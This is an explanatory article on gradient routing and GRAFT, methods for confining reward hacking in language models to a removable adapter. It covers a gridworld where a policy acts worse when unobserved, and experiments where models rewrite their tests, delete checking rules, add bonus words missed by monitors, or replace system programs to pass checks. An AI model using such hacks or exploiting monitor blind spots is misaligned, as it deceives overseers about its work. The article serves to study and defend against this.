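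The argument depends on the designers' rule that the reward may use only the labels. The board shows which square is the Diamond, so a program that could read the board as the agent does could easily give +1 for the Diamond and −1 for the Ghost. The rule makes sense as a model of overseers who cannot understand what the policy is looking at. But they might still train a second network to predict the labels from the board, using the episodes where they have full labels, and use its predictions to set the reward everywhere else. This should be easy in this gridworld, provided that the predictor cannot see the oversight flags. In a realistic task, the predictor could generalise incorrectly from the labelled cases, and the policy could exploit its errors as it would those of any other judge.

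The policy that training produces can also differ from the best policy under the reward. An agent rewarded for reaching the Ghost will eventually learn to go to it, but it may behave better earlier in training.

### Stopping the naive policy early

An April 2026 post, *Interpreting Gradient Routing’s Scalable Oversight Experiment*, made use of this gap. The replicators ran the original code with eight random seeds at 1% oversight, without changing the training procedure. The naive policy's true reward peaked and then fell, which they attribute to the policy learning to exploit the missing oversight. The routed policy's true reward first dipped and then rose. The original experiment had evaluated the naive policy late in training, when its true reward was well past its peak.

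They therefore added *early stopping*, a standard remedy for models that get worse with too much training. They held out some of the supervised episodes from training (half of them, in one variant), periodically measured the policy's reward on these episodes, and kept the version of the policy that scored highest. With settings chosen by hand, this performed almost as well as routing at 1% oversight.

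The naive policy still did slightly worse than routing, because its peak was lower. Their learning curves suggest that at some levels of oversight, routing reaches a reward that the naive policy never reaches during training. They also tried early stopping with random settings across a range of oversight levels, and found that it mostly matched routing but was unstable where oversight was very low. For that comparison, they estimated the original results by eye from a published graph and left out the confidence intervals, so the comparison is only rough.

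The naive policy's good phase is somewhat surprising with so few labels. At 1% oversight, a policy that has not yet learned to use the flags gets +1 from the Ghost in 99 cases out of 100 and −1 in the other, an average of 0.98, while the Diamond always gives 1. Each extra step reduces the reward by 3%, so a Diamond even one step farther away than the Ghost would give a lower expected reward. The two methods may therefore nearly tie at 1% partly because neither does very well with so little oversight.

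Early stopping also places a requirement on the labels that routing does not. The post states that the held-out episodes must be representative of the situations in which the policy will later act, and here those situations include the flags. A policy that goes to the Ghost only when the Ghost has no oversight would get a perfect score if every held-out board showed the agent that the Ghost has oversight. The overseers would then see no reason to stop training. They could catch this policy only with boards on which the Ghost's flag is off but they can still find out where the agent went.

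Hidden checks require episodes that the overseers can judge thoroughly but that look to the policy like episodes they cannot judge. A programmer can quickly arrange this in a simulation. Outside a simulation, it may be possible where full evaluation is expensive but can be done anywhere, since the overseers could pick cases at random without announcing them. It is impossible where nobody can evaluate the hard cases. Routing needs no labels from those cases, but measuring how well it worked would require some.

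Holding out labels also leaves fewer for training, and at 1% labelling there are already few. The replicators note that the result then depends more on which episodes happen to have labels.

Even with good held-out episodes, early stopping depends on the order in which the policy learns things. The penalised policy in the banana question goes through a similar good phase, after the flagged hacks have become rare and before "indeed" has spread. Stopping then loses little because the questions are easy. On a harder task, the policy might learn the hack long before it learned to do the work, and stopping in time would give an honest policy that had not learned much. With routing, the reward never favours the unlabelled Ghost over the labelled one, so as far as the reward is concerned, the designers can keep training for as long as the task requires.

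The original comparison should still have included early stopping, a simple baseline that removes much of the apparent advantage over naive training. The gridworld results do show that labels can be used to split a policy into removable parts, which early stopping does not do. They are much weaker evidence that splitting the policy is necessary to get good behaviour from few labels.

### The dispute over "scalable oversight"

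Cloud and colleagues presented the gridworld as an experiment in scalable oversight, which they describe as using limited labels effectively to get a policy that performs well. *Interpreting Gradient Routing's Scalable Oversight Experiment* disputes that label. It uses the term for methods that make the overseer better at judging difficult work. In *debate*, for example, models argue over an answer before a judge. In *iterated amplification*, a person splits a hard question into parts that copies of a model can answer, and the model then learns from the combined answers. In *recursive reward modelling*, people use trained models to help them evaluate the next model.

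Gradient routing does not make the overseers in the gridworld any better at recognising an unlabelled Ghost. The method also needs some reliable labels, which have to come from another source. The post therefore classes the experiment as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, with the added difficulty that the agent can see when it is being supervised.

This describes the experiment accurately, but under the 2016 definition it is not a reason to reject the original label, because Amodei and colleagues proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning as an approach to scalable oversight. The full labels correspond to their hard-to-obtain evaluations and the "reached something" labels to their easy-to-obtain signals, a match the post acknowledges. The disagreement is mostly about whether to use the term in its older or newer sense.

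The choice affects which comparisons are fair. If the gridworld is a semi-supervised problem, the method should be compared with other ways of learning from a few labels, not with debate. Besides early stopping, the post proposes two such methods: the network described above that learns to predict the reward from labelled episodes, and a penalty on the *mutual information* between the oversight flag and the agent's actions, which measures how much the actions reveal about the flag. An agent whose actions revealed nothing about the flag would have to treat a Ghost the same way with or without oversight, so it could not behave worse when unobserved. However, the post warns that a policy might learn to fool the estimate of mutual information instead. Neither the original baselines nor the replication included either method.

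No reply to the post from the original researchers is known. In an earlier comment, listed in *All of cloud's Comments + Replies*, one of them, Alex Cloud (username cloud), said that structuring a model's internals gives more control over how it generalises from limited supervision. For example, if a model represents people in one region and mathematical concepts in another, developers could let human feedback on its mathematical research update only the mathematical region. The model would then have less chance to learn to exploit the biases of the people giving the feedback. On this view, routing complements better overseers by limiting what a model can learn from their mistakes.

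Cloud and Alex Turner returned to the subject with Ward and colleagues in October 2026. They described the gridworld as an application of gradient routing to "weak oversight in RL", but "only in a toy setting". The 2024 paper had already called the setting simplistic and narrow. The 2026 paper also mentioned the 2024 paper's suggestion that gradient routing might be useful for scalable oversight.

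## How is the method applied to a language model?

Cloud and colleagues designed their gridworld policy with two experts from the start. A language model has usually been trained on text before reinforcement learning begins, so it has no unused part to hold an unwanted behaviour. In October 2026, Ward and colleagues published GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), a method that adds two small parts to an already trained model and trains only those. After training, the designers keep one part and switch off the other.

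### Two branches in every layer

An *adapter* is a small set of new parameters that developers add to a trained model and then train. GRAFT uses two adapters of equal size: a *retain adapter*, which the designers mean to keep, and a *forget adapter*, which they mean to remove. The model's original parameters stay frozen, so everything the policy learns from the reward has to go into one or the other.

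A language model is a stack of blocks, each with a feedforward layer (also called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron). The adapters run alongside this layer in every block. If x is the layer's input, the block now computes

MLP(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x)

where g_R is the retain adapter's branch and g_F the forget adapter's. Both branches have the same form:

g(x) = W_down ( SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x )

W_gate and W_up are tables of parameters that each turn x into n numbers, one for each neuron in the branch. SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. The symbol ⊙ means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry, so W_gate controls how strongly each neuron responds to an input. W_down then turns the n results back into a list as long as x. The model's own feedforward layers have the same form, so adding the two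 branches amounts to widening each layer by 2n neurons.

Before training, W_gate and W_up hold random numbers and W_down holds only zeros, so both branches output zero and training starts from exactly the model the developers already had. The random numbers differ between the adapters, so the adapters do not start as copies of each other.

An adapter has 3dnL parameters in all, where d is the length of x and L is the number of blocks. Ward and colleagues trained three openly available models, whose names end in their approximate numbers of parameters:

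| Model | d | L | n | Parameters in each adapter | Both adapters, as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 576 | 30 | 16 | 0.83 million | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 36 | 64 | 28.3 million | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 64 | 64 | 62.9 million | 0.4% |

GRAFT has no gate and always adds both adapter branches in full. This makes it closer to the gridworld control with a fixed, equal mixture, where the experts' specialisation faded, than to the gridworld version that worked. An unflagged hack can therefore change one adapter more than the other only if the two have already learned different things.

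### The loss for one answer

Ward and colleagues used GRPO for their reinforcement learning. Besides the advantage A, which compares an answer with others to the same prompt, its loss contains two more ingredients. Developers often sample a large batch of answers and then make several updates from it, so by the later updates the policy is no longer quite the one that produced the answers. GRPO therefore works with a ratio ρ for each token, the token's probability now divided by its probability when the program sampled it. The other ingredient is a penalty for drifting away from the original model. For an answer of T tokens, the loss is

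ℓ = −(1/T) · Σ [ min(ρ · A, clip(ρ) · A) − λ · D ]

where the sum runs over the tokens. The function clip(ρ) keeps the ratio within a fixed range, which was 0.8 to 1.2 for SmolLM2-135M and 0.8 to 1.28 for Qwen3-8B. Once a token's probability has moved beyond that range in the direction the advantage favours, the reward part of its gradient is zero. D estimates how far the policy has drifted from the model with both adapters off, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Ward and colleagues used 0.05 for the small model and 0 for Qwen3-8B.

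Answers in a group affect one another only through their advantages. Once the program has computed these, it treats them as constants, so the loss for the batch is a sum with one term per answer. The program can then choose which part of the network each term's gradient updates. It routes the gradient of the drift penalty in the same way, so a flagged answer has no direct effect on the retain adapter.

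### One training step

Each step starts with the *target task*, whose reward has a flaw. The program samples answers with both adapters on and scores them with that reward. It also samples a smaller number of *anchor* answers with the forget adapter off, usually from another task where hacking is impossible. The monitor then flags some of the target answers, but the flags do not change any reward.

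Next, the program computes the loss of each answer with the same adapters on as when it sampled the answer. It multiplies the gradient by a weight that depends on the kind of answer and on the adapter:

| Answer | Adapters on | Weight for the retain adapter | Weight for the forget adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, unflagged | both | 1 | 1 |
| Target, flagged | both | 0 | 2 |
| Anchor | retain only | 1 | 0 |

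A simple implementation adds up the gradients separately for the three kinds of answer. With N answers in the batch, anchors included, the adapters receive

retain: (G_unflagged + G_anchor) / N

forget: (G_unflagged + 2 · G_flagged) / N

where each G is the sum for the adapter in question. The optimiser turns these into updates, and the next step begins with new samples from the changed policy.

The weights apply to parameters, not activations, as in the work of Shilov and colleagues. The gradient from a flagged answer can therefore still pass back through the retain adapter to the forget adapter in earlier blocks.

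Unflagged answers update both adapters because nobody knows which are honest. If they updated only the retain adapter, the policy would learn every hack the monitor missed entirely in the part that the designers keep. Shilov and colleagues treated uncertain text in the same way. The drawback is that some of what the policy learns about the actual task may go into the forget adapter and be deleted with it. The loss is worse when the monitor flags an honest answer by mistake, because that answer updates only the forget adapter.

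### Double weight for flagged answers

The example with two parameters, a and b, shows why flagged answers have a weight of 2. The first step raises the output by 1 in ordinary training, but by only 0.5 when the gradient reaches b alone. Doubling the gradient moves b from 0 to 1, so the output rises by 1, as in ordinary training.

Without the doubling, the policy would learn flagged behaviour about half as fast as unflagged behaviour. In the banana question, "actually" and "indeed" both earn 1.1, but each sampled "actually" would reinforce that word only about half as much as each sampled "indeed" would reinforce "indeed". Since the policy samples more of whatever it has learned, it could come to use "indeed" more often. The monitor would then act as a hidden part of the reward, because its flags would affect which word the policy learns to use.

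In a real network, doubling restores the balance only approximately. A small gradient step on an answer changes the logarithm of its probability by about

α · A · (s_R + s_F)

where α is the step size and s_R and s_F are the squared lengths of the log-probability's gradient in the two adapters. Routing a flagged answer with double weight changes this to α · A · 2s_F, which is the same only if s_R and s_F are equal. Ward and colleagues give equal adapter size as a condition for their argument, and leave adapters of different sizes to later work. Even with equal sizes, the forget adapter could come to have larger gradients on hacks than the retain adapter. The doubling would then be too strong, and training would favour flagged hacks over unflagged ones. That would be a less worrying error than the opposite one, because flagged hacks are the ones that routing keeps out of the retain adapter.

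### Preserving the weights in the optimiser

The formula above assumes plain gradient steps, but Ward and colleagues train with a version of Adam. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and changes the parameter in proportion to m / √v. Dividing by √v largely cancels changes in the overall size of the parameter's gradients.

Suppose half the target answers in every batch are flagged, there are no anchors, and every answer has a gradient of 1 for one parameter in each adapter. Without routing, the average gradient would be 1 in both adapters. Routing would reduce it to 0.5 in the retain adapter and raise it to 1.5 in the forget adapter. Adam would divide the first by 0.5 and the second by 1.5, so both parameters would take the same step as they would without routing.

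Adam would enlarge the effect of unflagged answers on the retain adapter, though flagged answers would still contribute nothing to it. If the monitor flagged 95% of answers, the retain parameter's average gradient would be 0.05, and Adam would magnify it twentyfold. The unflagged 5%, including any hacks the monitor missed, would then move the retain adapter as far as a whole batch normally does.

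GRAFT avoids this by using different gradients for the two averages:

m ← β₁ · m + (1 − β₁) · g

v ← β₂ · v + (1 − β₂) · ḡ²

Here β₁ and β₂ are constants that control how quickly the averages change. The routed gradient is g, and ḡ is what the gradient would have been if both adapters had learned from every target answer with a weight of 1. In the example with half the answers flagged, ḡ is 1 for both adapters, so their parameters take steps proportional to 0.5 and 1.5, which add up to 2, as they would without routing. The program can compute ḡ without extra passes if it has kept separate gradient sums for unflagged, flagged and anchor answers.

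For the forget adapter, ḡ is an average over target answers only, because the adapter is off for the anchors. Averaging over the whole batch would make ḡ smaller, and Adam would then speed up the forget adapter compared with the retain adapter.

Roland and colleagues, following Shilov and colleagues, gave each part of their network its own Adam optimiser. Separate optimisers would not be enough here, because Adam already keeps separate averages for each parameter, and the routed gradients themselves distort those averages. The problem is also more serious in reinforcement learning than when a model learns from a fixed collection of text. A behaviour that the policy learns slightly faster turns up more often in the next batch, so a small difference in speed can grow.

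### Advantages when some answers are flagged

GRPO normally subtracts the mean reward of the whole group from each answer's reward, so the group's advantages add up to zero. Flagged answers tend to have high rewards, because otherwise the policy would not learn to hack. Since they don't update the retain adapter, the answers that do update it would tend to have a negative average advantage. GRAFT corrects for this by subtracting the mean reward of the unflagged answers alone.

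For example, suppose a group has four answers, one honest, one an unflagged hack, one wrong and one a flagged hack. Before the division by the standard deviation, their advantages are as follows:

| Answer | Reward | Minus the mean of all four (0.8) | Minus the mean of the unflagged three (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Unflagged hack | 1.1 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
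| Flagged hack | 1.1 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| *Sum of the unflagged three* | | −0.3 | 0 |

With the ordinary mean, updates to the retain adapter would do more to make its sampled answers less likely than to make any of them more likely. Ward and colleagues found that this made the model less stable once the forget adapter was off. The standard deviation still comes from all the answers in the group.

In ordinary training, subtracting the same number from every reward does not change the expected update, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 and no update can raise them all together. Ward and colleagues conclude from this that their change makes training smoother without altering the resulting policy.

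This reasoning applies better to the complete policy than to either adapter. The retain adapter learns from only three of the four answers, and the change raises the advantage of all three by 0.1. Compared with using the ordinary mean, this pushes the retain adapter towards unflagged answers, honest or not, and away from flagged ones. The forget adapter is pushed the opposite way, because the extra 0.1 counts double for the flagged answer. If the adapters have equal influence, these effects cancel while both are on, but only the retain adapter's effect remains once the forget adapter is removed.

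Ward and colleagues mention a smaller distortion. The mean that the program subtracts from an unflagged answer's reward includes that reward, which shrinks the answer's advantage. The honest answer in the example has an advantage of 0.3, but it would have 0.45 if it were compared with the mean of the other two unflagged answers (0.55). The flagged answer's advantage doesn't shrink, because its reward is not part of the mean. The groups had 16 answers for Qwen3-8B and 32 for the small model, so the effect is slight when most of a group is unflagged. But if the policy hacks detectably in 15 answers out of 16, the mean is just the remaining answer's reward, so that answer has an advantage of zero and neither adapter learns from its reward, even if it is the one honest solution. If all 16 are flagged, the program uses the mean of the whole group instead.

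### Anchor updates

The designers will deploy the model with the forget adapter off, which is its *deployment configuration*. Both adapters are on whenever the policy answers the target task, so those answers don't show how the model performs in its deployment configuration. *Anchor updates* are training steps taken in that configuration so that the model still works after the forget adapter is removed.

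Anchor answers can also move a wanted skill into the retain adapter. In the two-parameter model, suppose the output now represents the skill of naming the right colour. Unflagged answers have trained both parameters equally, so a and b are both 0.5, and removing b would halve the skill. An anchor answer uses a alone, so its output is 0.5 instead of 1, and the update raises a to 0.75. With both parameters on, the output is now 1.25, which is too high, so the next ordinary update lowers each by 0.125. As the two kinds of update alternate, a approaches 1 and b approaches 0. In a language model, this requires an anchor task that exercises the same skill as the target task, or a related one.

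Earlier forms of gradient routing handled the damage from removal in other ways. Cloud and colleagues removed the extra neurons from their language model, then trained it for a few steps on ordinary text to repair the damage. Shilov and colleagues prepared the model for removal during training by setting the forget parameters to zero whenever it processed text they were confident was harmless. In an experiment on removing Spanish from a bilingual model, they did this for a quarter of the English stories when the labels were perfect. Roland and colleagues usually trained their core on general text with every extra module off. In their main test on real data, they turned on a random module for one in five batches of general text so that the core would work with or without it.

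In GRAFT's setting, an unflagged answer may still be unsafe, so the harmless cases must come from another source. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on number puzzles with answers written in Python, and used medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website, as anchors. Each round had 1,024 puzzle answers and 64 anchors.

The researchers also trained SmolLM2-135M on six small tasks. They struggled to design anchor tasks that differed from the target tasks but were similar enough to help with them, so they used the target tasks themselves as anchors, with the forget adapter off and a penalty of 2 for flagged answers. There were 128 anchor answers for every 512 target answers, so the monitor affected the reward for a fifth of all answers. With no target answers, this version would be an ordinary reward penalty. Its results therefore reflect both routing and penalising.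 In the Qwen3-8B experiment, the monitor had no effect on any reward.

Hacks among the anchors would be dangerous in reinforcement learning, because each rewarded hack makes the deployment configuration more likely to produce another. They are less dangerous in *supervised fine-tuning*, where a model learns to imitate a fixed set of examples and cannot add to them. GRAFT needs only a few changes to work there. The program skips the advantages, the loss measures how improbable each example is under the model, and examples labelled as hacks replace flagged answers. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B this way, using a random 1% of the unlabelled examples as anchors, although about 44% of the unlabelled examples contained hacks.

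### MLP branches and LoRA

Most developers who train adapters for language models use *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation). A LoRA adapter leaves a table of parameters W frozen and adds to it the product of two much thinner tables, A and B. With a retain adapter and a forget adapter on the same table, the layer uses

W + A₁B₁ + A₂B₂

Ward and colleagues tried this and report that it separated the behaviours less well than MLP branches did, though they give no figures for the comparison. They explain this with an extreme case in which each product is replaced by a table, Δ₁ or Δ₂, whose entries can take any value. The loss then depends only on the sum W + Δ₁ + Δ₂, so adding a small number to an entry of Δ₁ changes the loss exactly as much as adding it to the same entry of Δ₂. The two tables therefore always have the same gradient, whatever they have already learned. Half of what the model learned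 from each unflagged hack would go into the retain adapter, even if the forget adapter already specialised in hacking.

The parameters a and b behave the same way. When b already produces most of the output, an unflagged case leaves little for either to learn, but they still learn equal shares of it.

Real LoRA adapters are less extreme. The gradient for B₁ depends on A₁, and the gradient for B₂ on A₂, so the adapters can learn different things from the same case. Ward and colleagues expect a weaker form of the problem to build up anyway and make the adapters similar. Without published measurements, it is hard to tell how large this effect is or whether it explains the difference they observed.

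Both MLP branches receive the same error signal at the output, but the gradient for each branch's W_down is that signal multiplied by the activations of the branch's own neurons. If the forget adapter's neurons respond strongly to a hack and the retain adapter's neurons hardly respond, most of the change to the two W_down matrices occurs in the forget adapter. The design allows this difference in activations but doesn't guarantee that it will develop.

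### Removal and cost

After training, the designers remove the forget adapter by setting its W_down to zero, so its branch outputs zero for every input. They don't train the model any further. For Qwen3-32B, Ward and colleagues merged the original feedforward layer and both branches into a single layer with 128 extra neurons, so that standard software could run the result as an ordinary Qwen3 model.

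GRAFT takes roughly as much compute as training ordinary adapters with the same number of parameters. Ward and colleagues wrote custom code to process the different routes in parallel instead of in separate passes, and they expect the overhead to almost disappear for larger models. A run with Qwen3-8B took two to four hours on one H200, a data-centre processor. The reward usually levelled off after about as many steps as in ordinary reinforcement learning. In some of the small tasks, however, hacking in the deployment configuration declined only after that point, so developers who stopped training as soon as the reward levelled off would deploy a model that hacked more than it would have after longer training.

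## What happened when language models were trained this way?

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on three language models. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on number puzzles with a test it could tamper with, and SmolLM2-135M on six short tasks, one of which includes the banana question. They trained the third model, Qwen3-32B, to imitate records of other models' programming work, which is supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. As far as the researchers know, earlier work had applied gradient routing only to models of up to 5 billion parameters.

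### Number puzzles with an editable test

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) designed the puzzles in *Countdown-Code* to study how reward hacking begins. The model receives two short Python files. The first contains some numbers, a target and a blank, which the model has to fill with an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and reaches the target. For example, if the numbers are 44, 19 and 35 and the target is 98, the model could write 44 + 19 + 35. The second file contains the program that tests the expression. The model returns both files, and it earns the reward if the returned test passes and the reply has the right format.

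Because the model returns the test along with its answer, it can earn the reward without solving the puzzle. There are three ways to do this:

- It can rewrite the test so that it accepts anything.
- It can delete only the rule that each number must appear once, after which the "expression" 98 passes.
- It can change the puzzle, for example by replacing the three numbers with the single number 98.

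The monitor in Ward and colleagues' experiment flags tests that accept anything, and misses the other two hacks.

This blind spot is artificial. Every hack changes something other than the blank, so a program that compares the returned files with the originals would catch them all, as Khalifa and colleagues point out. When they trained another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with penalties based on complete detection, hacking fell below 20% and the share of puzzles the model solved kept rising. Nobody would need GRAFT for this task. The task is useful for research because a program can check whether the model solved the original puzzle, so researchers can count exactly how many hacks a deliberately weakened monitor misses.

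The choice of starting model also affects what such an experiment can find. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, and only two learned to hack. Qwen3-8B was among the six that did not. They then warmed it up on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, of which about 1.2% happened to be hacks. After the same reinforcement learning, it hacked in over 96% of its answers in their final evaluation. In Ward and colleagues' experiment, the starting model already hacked in 4.7% of its answers, so training had hacks to reinforce.

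They compared GRAFT with a reward penalty and with a control that had the same two adapters but no routing. In the control, every target answer updated both adapters, and the researchers then removed one of them. The results were as follows:

| Model | Answers that hack | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.7% | none |
| Reward penalty | about 26%, by deleting the rule | 3 |
| Two adapters without routing, one removed | about 22% | 3 |
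| GRAFT, both adapters on | up to 38%, by rewriting the test | 8 |
| GRAFT, forget adapter removed | 1.6% | 8 |
| GRAFT without anchor updates, forget adapter removed | 0.4% | 3 |

The penalty stopped the model from rewriting the test, but the model then learned to delete the rule, which the monitor did not flag. With GRAFT, rewriting the test still earned as much reward as any other hack, and the complete policy kept doing it openly. Removing the forget adapter then reduced hacking to 1.6%. The control shows that deleting half of the new parameters does not by itself explain the drop.

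The deployed model also solved more puzzles than the starting model. Ward and colleagues report an improvement of roughly 16 percentage points in their main text, but their appendix lists solve rates of 60.2% before training and 79.2% after, a gain of 19 points. Rounding can't explain the discrepancy. They measured the solve rate on a version of the task where hacking is impossible, so the 79.2% includes no successful hacks.

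Leaving out the anchor updates made no significant difference here. The model solved 77.8% of the puzzles without them, so the practice on LeetCode problems can't account for most of the improvement. Ward and colleagues suspect that the anchor updates would become necessary in a longer run.

The low hack rate is weaker evidence about unseen hacks than it appears. With both adapters on, the policy learned to rewrite the test, and the two hacks that the monitor misses never became established during training, so the retain adapter had few unflagged hacks to learn from. GRAFT avoided the problem that the penalty had created, which is a real advantage, but the experiment did little to test what happens when a policy keeps producing unflagged hacks.

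Confining new learning to the forget adapter also doesn't explain why the deployed model hacked less than the starting model. If the retain adapter had learned nothing about hacking, the rate should have stayed near 4.7%. Some of the drop may have come from the model solving more puzzles, which leaves fewer where it might hack instead. GRAFT's change to the advantages may also have contributed, because it pushes the retain adapter away from flagged answers.

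It also helped that the retain adapter had plenty of honest solutions to learn from, because the complete policy hacked in at most 38% of its answers. At the 96% rate that Khalifa and colleagues observed, the adapter would have had hardly any.

The averages are fairly precise. GRAFT's hack rate has a standard error of 0.4 points over eight runs, so individual runs typically differed from the average by about one point. The baselines had only three runs each, but chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points.

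Other methods may also do well on these puzzles. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes VARL, a method that combines the flawed reward with a second reward learned from demonstrations. On Countdown-Code, VARL nearly matched a model trained on the true reward and hacked very little when a tenth of the demonstrations contained hacks. It uses demonstrations instead of the monitor that GRAFT relies on. Ward and colleagues did not include VARL in their comparison.

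### Puzzles where only half the prompts allow hacking

In the main experiment, the model could hack every puzzle. Ward and colleagues also ran a version in which half the prompts allowed no hacking. In those prompts, they told the model that only its expression counted and that changes to the test would be ignored, and they rewarded it accordingly. A policy that hacked at every opportunity would still practise solving puzzles honestly on those prompts.

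All the methods then reached roughly the same solve rate. *Inoculation prompting*, in which the model trains with an instruction to hack that developers later remove, did as well as GRAFT on solve rate and hack rate. The researchers wrote several such instructions, ranging from permission to hack ("It's acceptable to rewrite" the test) to a direct order.

This weakens the case for GRAFT, because inoculation prompting is simpler. It needs a suitable instruction but no monitor or extra parameters. Real training also usually mixes many tasks, and probably not every prompt would have an exploitable loophole, so the half-hackable version may be closer to ordinary practice than the main experiment in this respect.

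Inoculation prompting has its own drawbacks. When Khalifa and colleagues tried it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking almost stopped once they removed the instruction, but the solve rate fell early in training and only partly recovered. Filtering hacks out of the warm-up examples worked better than anything they did during reinforcement learning. Hacking then stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. This filtering requires someone to check the examples for correctness, but only once.

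### Choosing a model from the monitor's verdicts

A developer doesn't know how often the model hacks, only how often the monitor flags it. Ward and colleagues worked out which of their Qwen3-8B models such a developer would have chosen. They ranked the models by

reward − 2 × share of flagged answers

where the reward is the flawed one used in training. This seems a sensible rule, since it subtracts more for each flagged hack than the hack earned.

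To see what the rule favours, let s be the share of answers that solve the puzzle, u the share of unflagged hacks and d the share of flagged ones. All three pass the returned test, so, leaving aside the format requirement, the reward is s + u + d. The score is then

s + u + d − 2d = s + u − d

An unflagged hack therefore counts as much as a solution. Suppose one model solves 75% of the puzzles and never hacks, while another solves 60% and hacks a further 28% by deleting the rule. The first scores 0.75 and the second 0.88, so the developer would deploy the second.

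Something like this happened with the actual models. Leaving GRAFT aside, the model with the highest score had trained with a reward penalty, and it hacked in 28% of its answers. (The 26% in the table covers only answers that deleted the rule.)

The same rule can rank a penalised model above one trained with GRAFT. In deployment, the GRAFT model earns reward mainly by solving puzzles, while the penalised model solves some and hacks others. A developer who compared the two only on reward and flags could well discard the one that hacks less. To avoid this, the developer would have to choose GRAFT because they understood how penalties go wrong, or find a better way to count hacks.

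The same difficulty affects the comparison between GRAFT and the penalty. Ward and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method, using only the reward and the flags, as a developer would have to. They arrived at 0.000167 for GRAFT and 0.0005 for the penalty. Because unflagged hacks raise the reward, this tuning can favour learning rates at which a penalised model hacks unseen. It makes the baseline realistic, but it also means that the two models differ in learning rate as well as in how they use the monitor.

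The control without routing used the same learning rate as GRAFT, so the difference between 22% and 1.6% is better evidence that routing matters. Inoculation prompting was not tuned separately and used the learning rate chosen for training without any intervention, which may partly explain its poorer results in the main experiment. The researchers tuned the remaining settings, such as batch size, on ordinary training, which should not have given GRAFT an advantage.

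### Six small tasks

In the second experiment, Ward and colleagues trained SmolLM2-135M on six tasks in which hacks are easy to recognise. The banana question comes from one of these tasks, object_qa. On questions about colour, each different word from the list ("indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite") earns the bonus of 0.1, up to a total of 0.3. Questions about an object's size or category, or whether it occurs in nature, carry no bonus.

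The monitor misses a hack only when "indeed" appears on its own, so an unflagged hack can earn at most 0.1, while a flagged one can earn three times as much. Without a monitor, the policy can therefore earn more by using several of these words, which makes its hacking easy to detect.

The other tasks have similar gaps:

| Task | Hack | When hacking pays | What the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|---|
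| Repeat a phrase | Repeat it too often | The prompt asks for exactly one repetition | Repetitions with other words between them |
| Add three-digit numbers | Use the four words above | The sum is over 1,000 | Any of the words except "indeed", if "indeed" is absent |
| Sort a list of digits | Copy the list unsorted | The prompt gives no output format | Copies with commas or other text between the digits |
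| Answer questions about objects | Use the four words above | The question is about colour | "Indeed" on its own |
| Name a city's country | Use the four words above | The city is in the Americas | Any of the words except "indeed", if "indeed" is absent |
| Answer in the manner a persona calls for | Add flattering words | The question is open-ended | Flattery without the word "beautiful" |

Penalising and filtering left almost only undetectable hacks. Ordinary training, and training with two adapters but no routing, produced both detectable and undetectable hacks. GRAFT's complete policy also learned to hack, but it did not learn to avoid the detectable forms. After the researchers removed its forget adapter, it hacked less than any other trained model in the comparison. Its average hack rates were so close to the untrained model's that the two points overlap in the researchers' plot.

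Unlike the number puzzles, these tasks tested whether GRAFT can remove hacks the monitor never flagged. In some of them, the complete policy kept producing unflagged hacks throughout training, and each of those answers could update the retain adapter. The model still rarely hacked after removal, which is the most direct evidence in Ward and colleagues' work that GRAFT can do this.

Besides routing, the training penalised flagged hacks in the anchors (128 of every 640 answers). This penalty could explain part of the drop in flagged hacking.

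The anchor penalty is a less likely explanation for the lack of unflagged hacks. It does not apply to an anchor answer with only "indeed", so if anything, the anchors push the retain adapter towards learning that hack.

Ward and colleagues also ran the tasks with anchors that did not involve the monitor, using prompts on which hacking earns nothing, such as questions about an object's category. The deployed model never hacked, even with one anchor answer for every 16 routed ones. Models trained with a penalty still hacked in five of the six tasks, even when half their training came from these safe prompts. But training on the safe prompts often improved performance on the wanted task by itself, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from GRAFT.

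Without anchors, the deployed model almost completely lost the ability to do the wanted task in two cases, and did worse than the untrained model in a third. Its hack rate was still very low, but a low hack rate alone doesn't show that the method works, because a model that no longer gives sensible answers doesn't hack either.

Even with anchors, GRAFT often did worse at the wanted task than a penalty did. One possible cause is that removing the forget adapter also removes whatever it learned from honest answers. Another is that hacking can crowd out the wanted behaviour. This conflict is greatest in the sorting task, where an answer can't both copy the digits' original order and sort them. But in object_qa, "A banana is actually yellow" is both a hack and a correct answer, so learning to hack doesn't stop the policy from learning to answer correctly.

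The choice of tasks also helped GRAFT. Ward and colleagues picked tasks on which a penalty would fail, then adjusted them until ordinary training produced many detectable hacks. They did not make these adjustments to improve GRAFT's results, but the method depends on having many flagged hacks. When they swapped the flagged and unflagged words in the addition task, the GRAFT-trained model hacked at a rate of about 60%. The experiment shows that GRAFT can work under favourable conditions, on behaviour as simple as using a particular word.

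### Imitating other models' work

For the third experiment, Ward and colleagues needed examples of hacking in longer, more realistic work. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) had collected 331 tasks in *Terminal Wrench* in which an AI agent operates a computer by typing commands. They include tasks in software engineering, system administration and security. Each has an automated check that the agent can pass without doing the work properly.

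To find these weaknesses, Bercovich and colleagues had instructed three advanced models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, to look for ways around the checks. They recorded 3,632 successful hacks from these runs and 2,352 honest solutions from runs without the instruction. In about 62% of the hacks, the agent's output passed the tests but contained no working logic. Other hacks were more elaborate, such as replacing one of the computer's own programs with a version that helped the agent pass.

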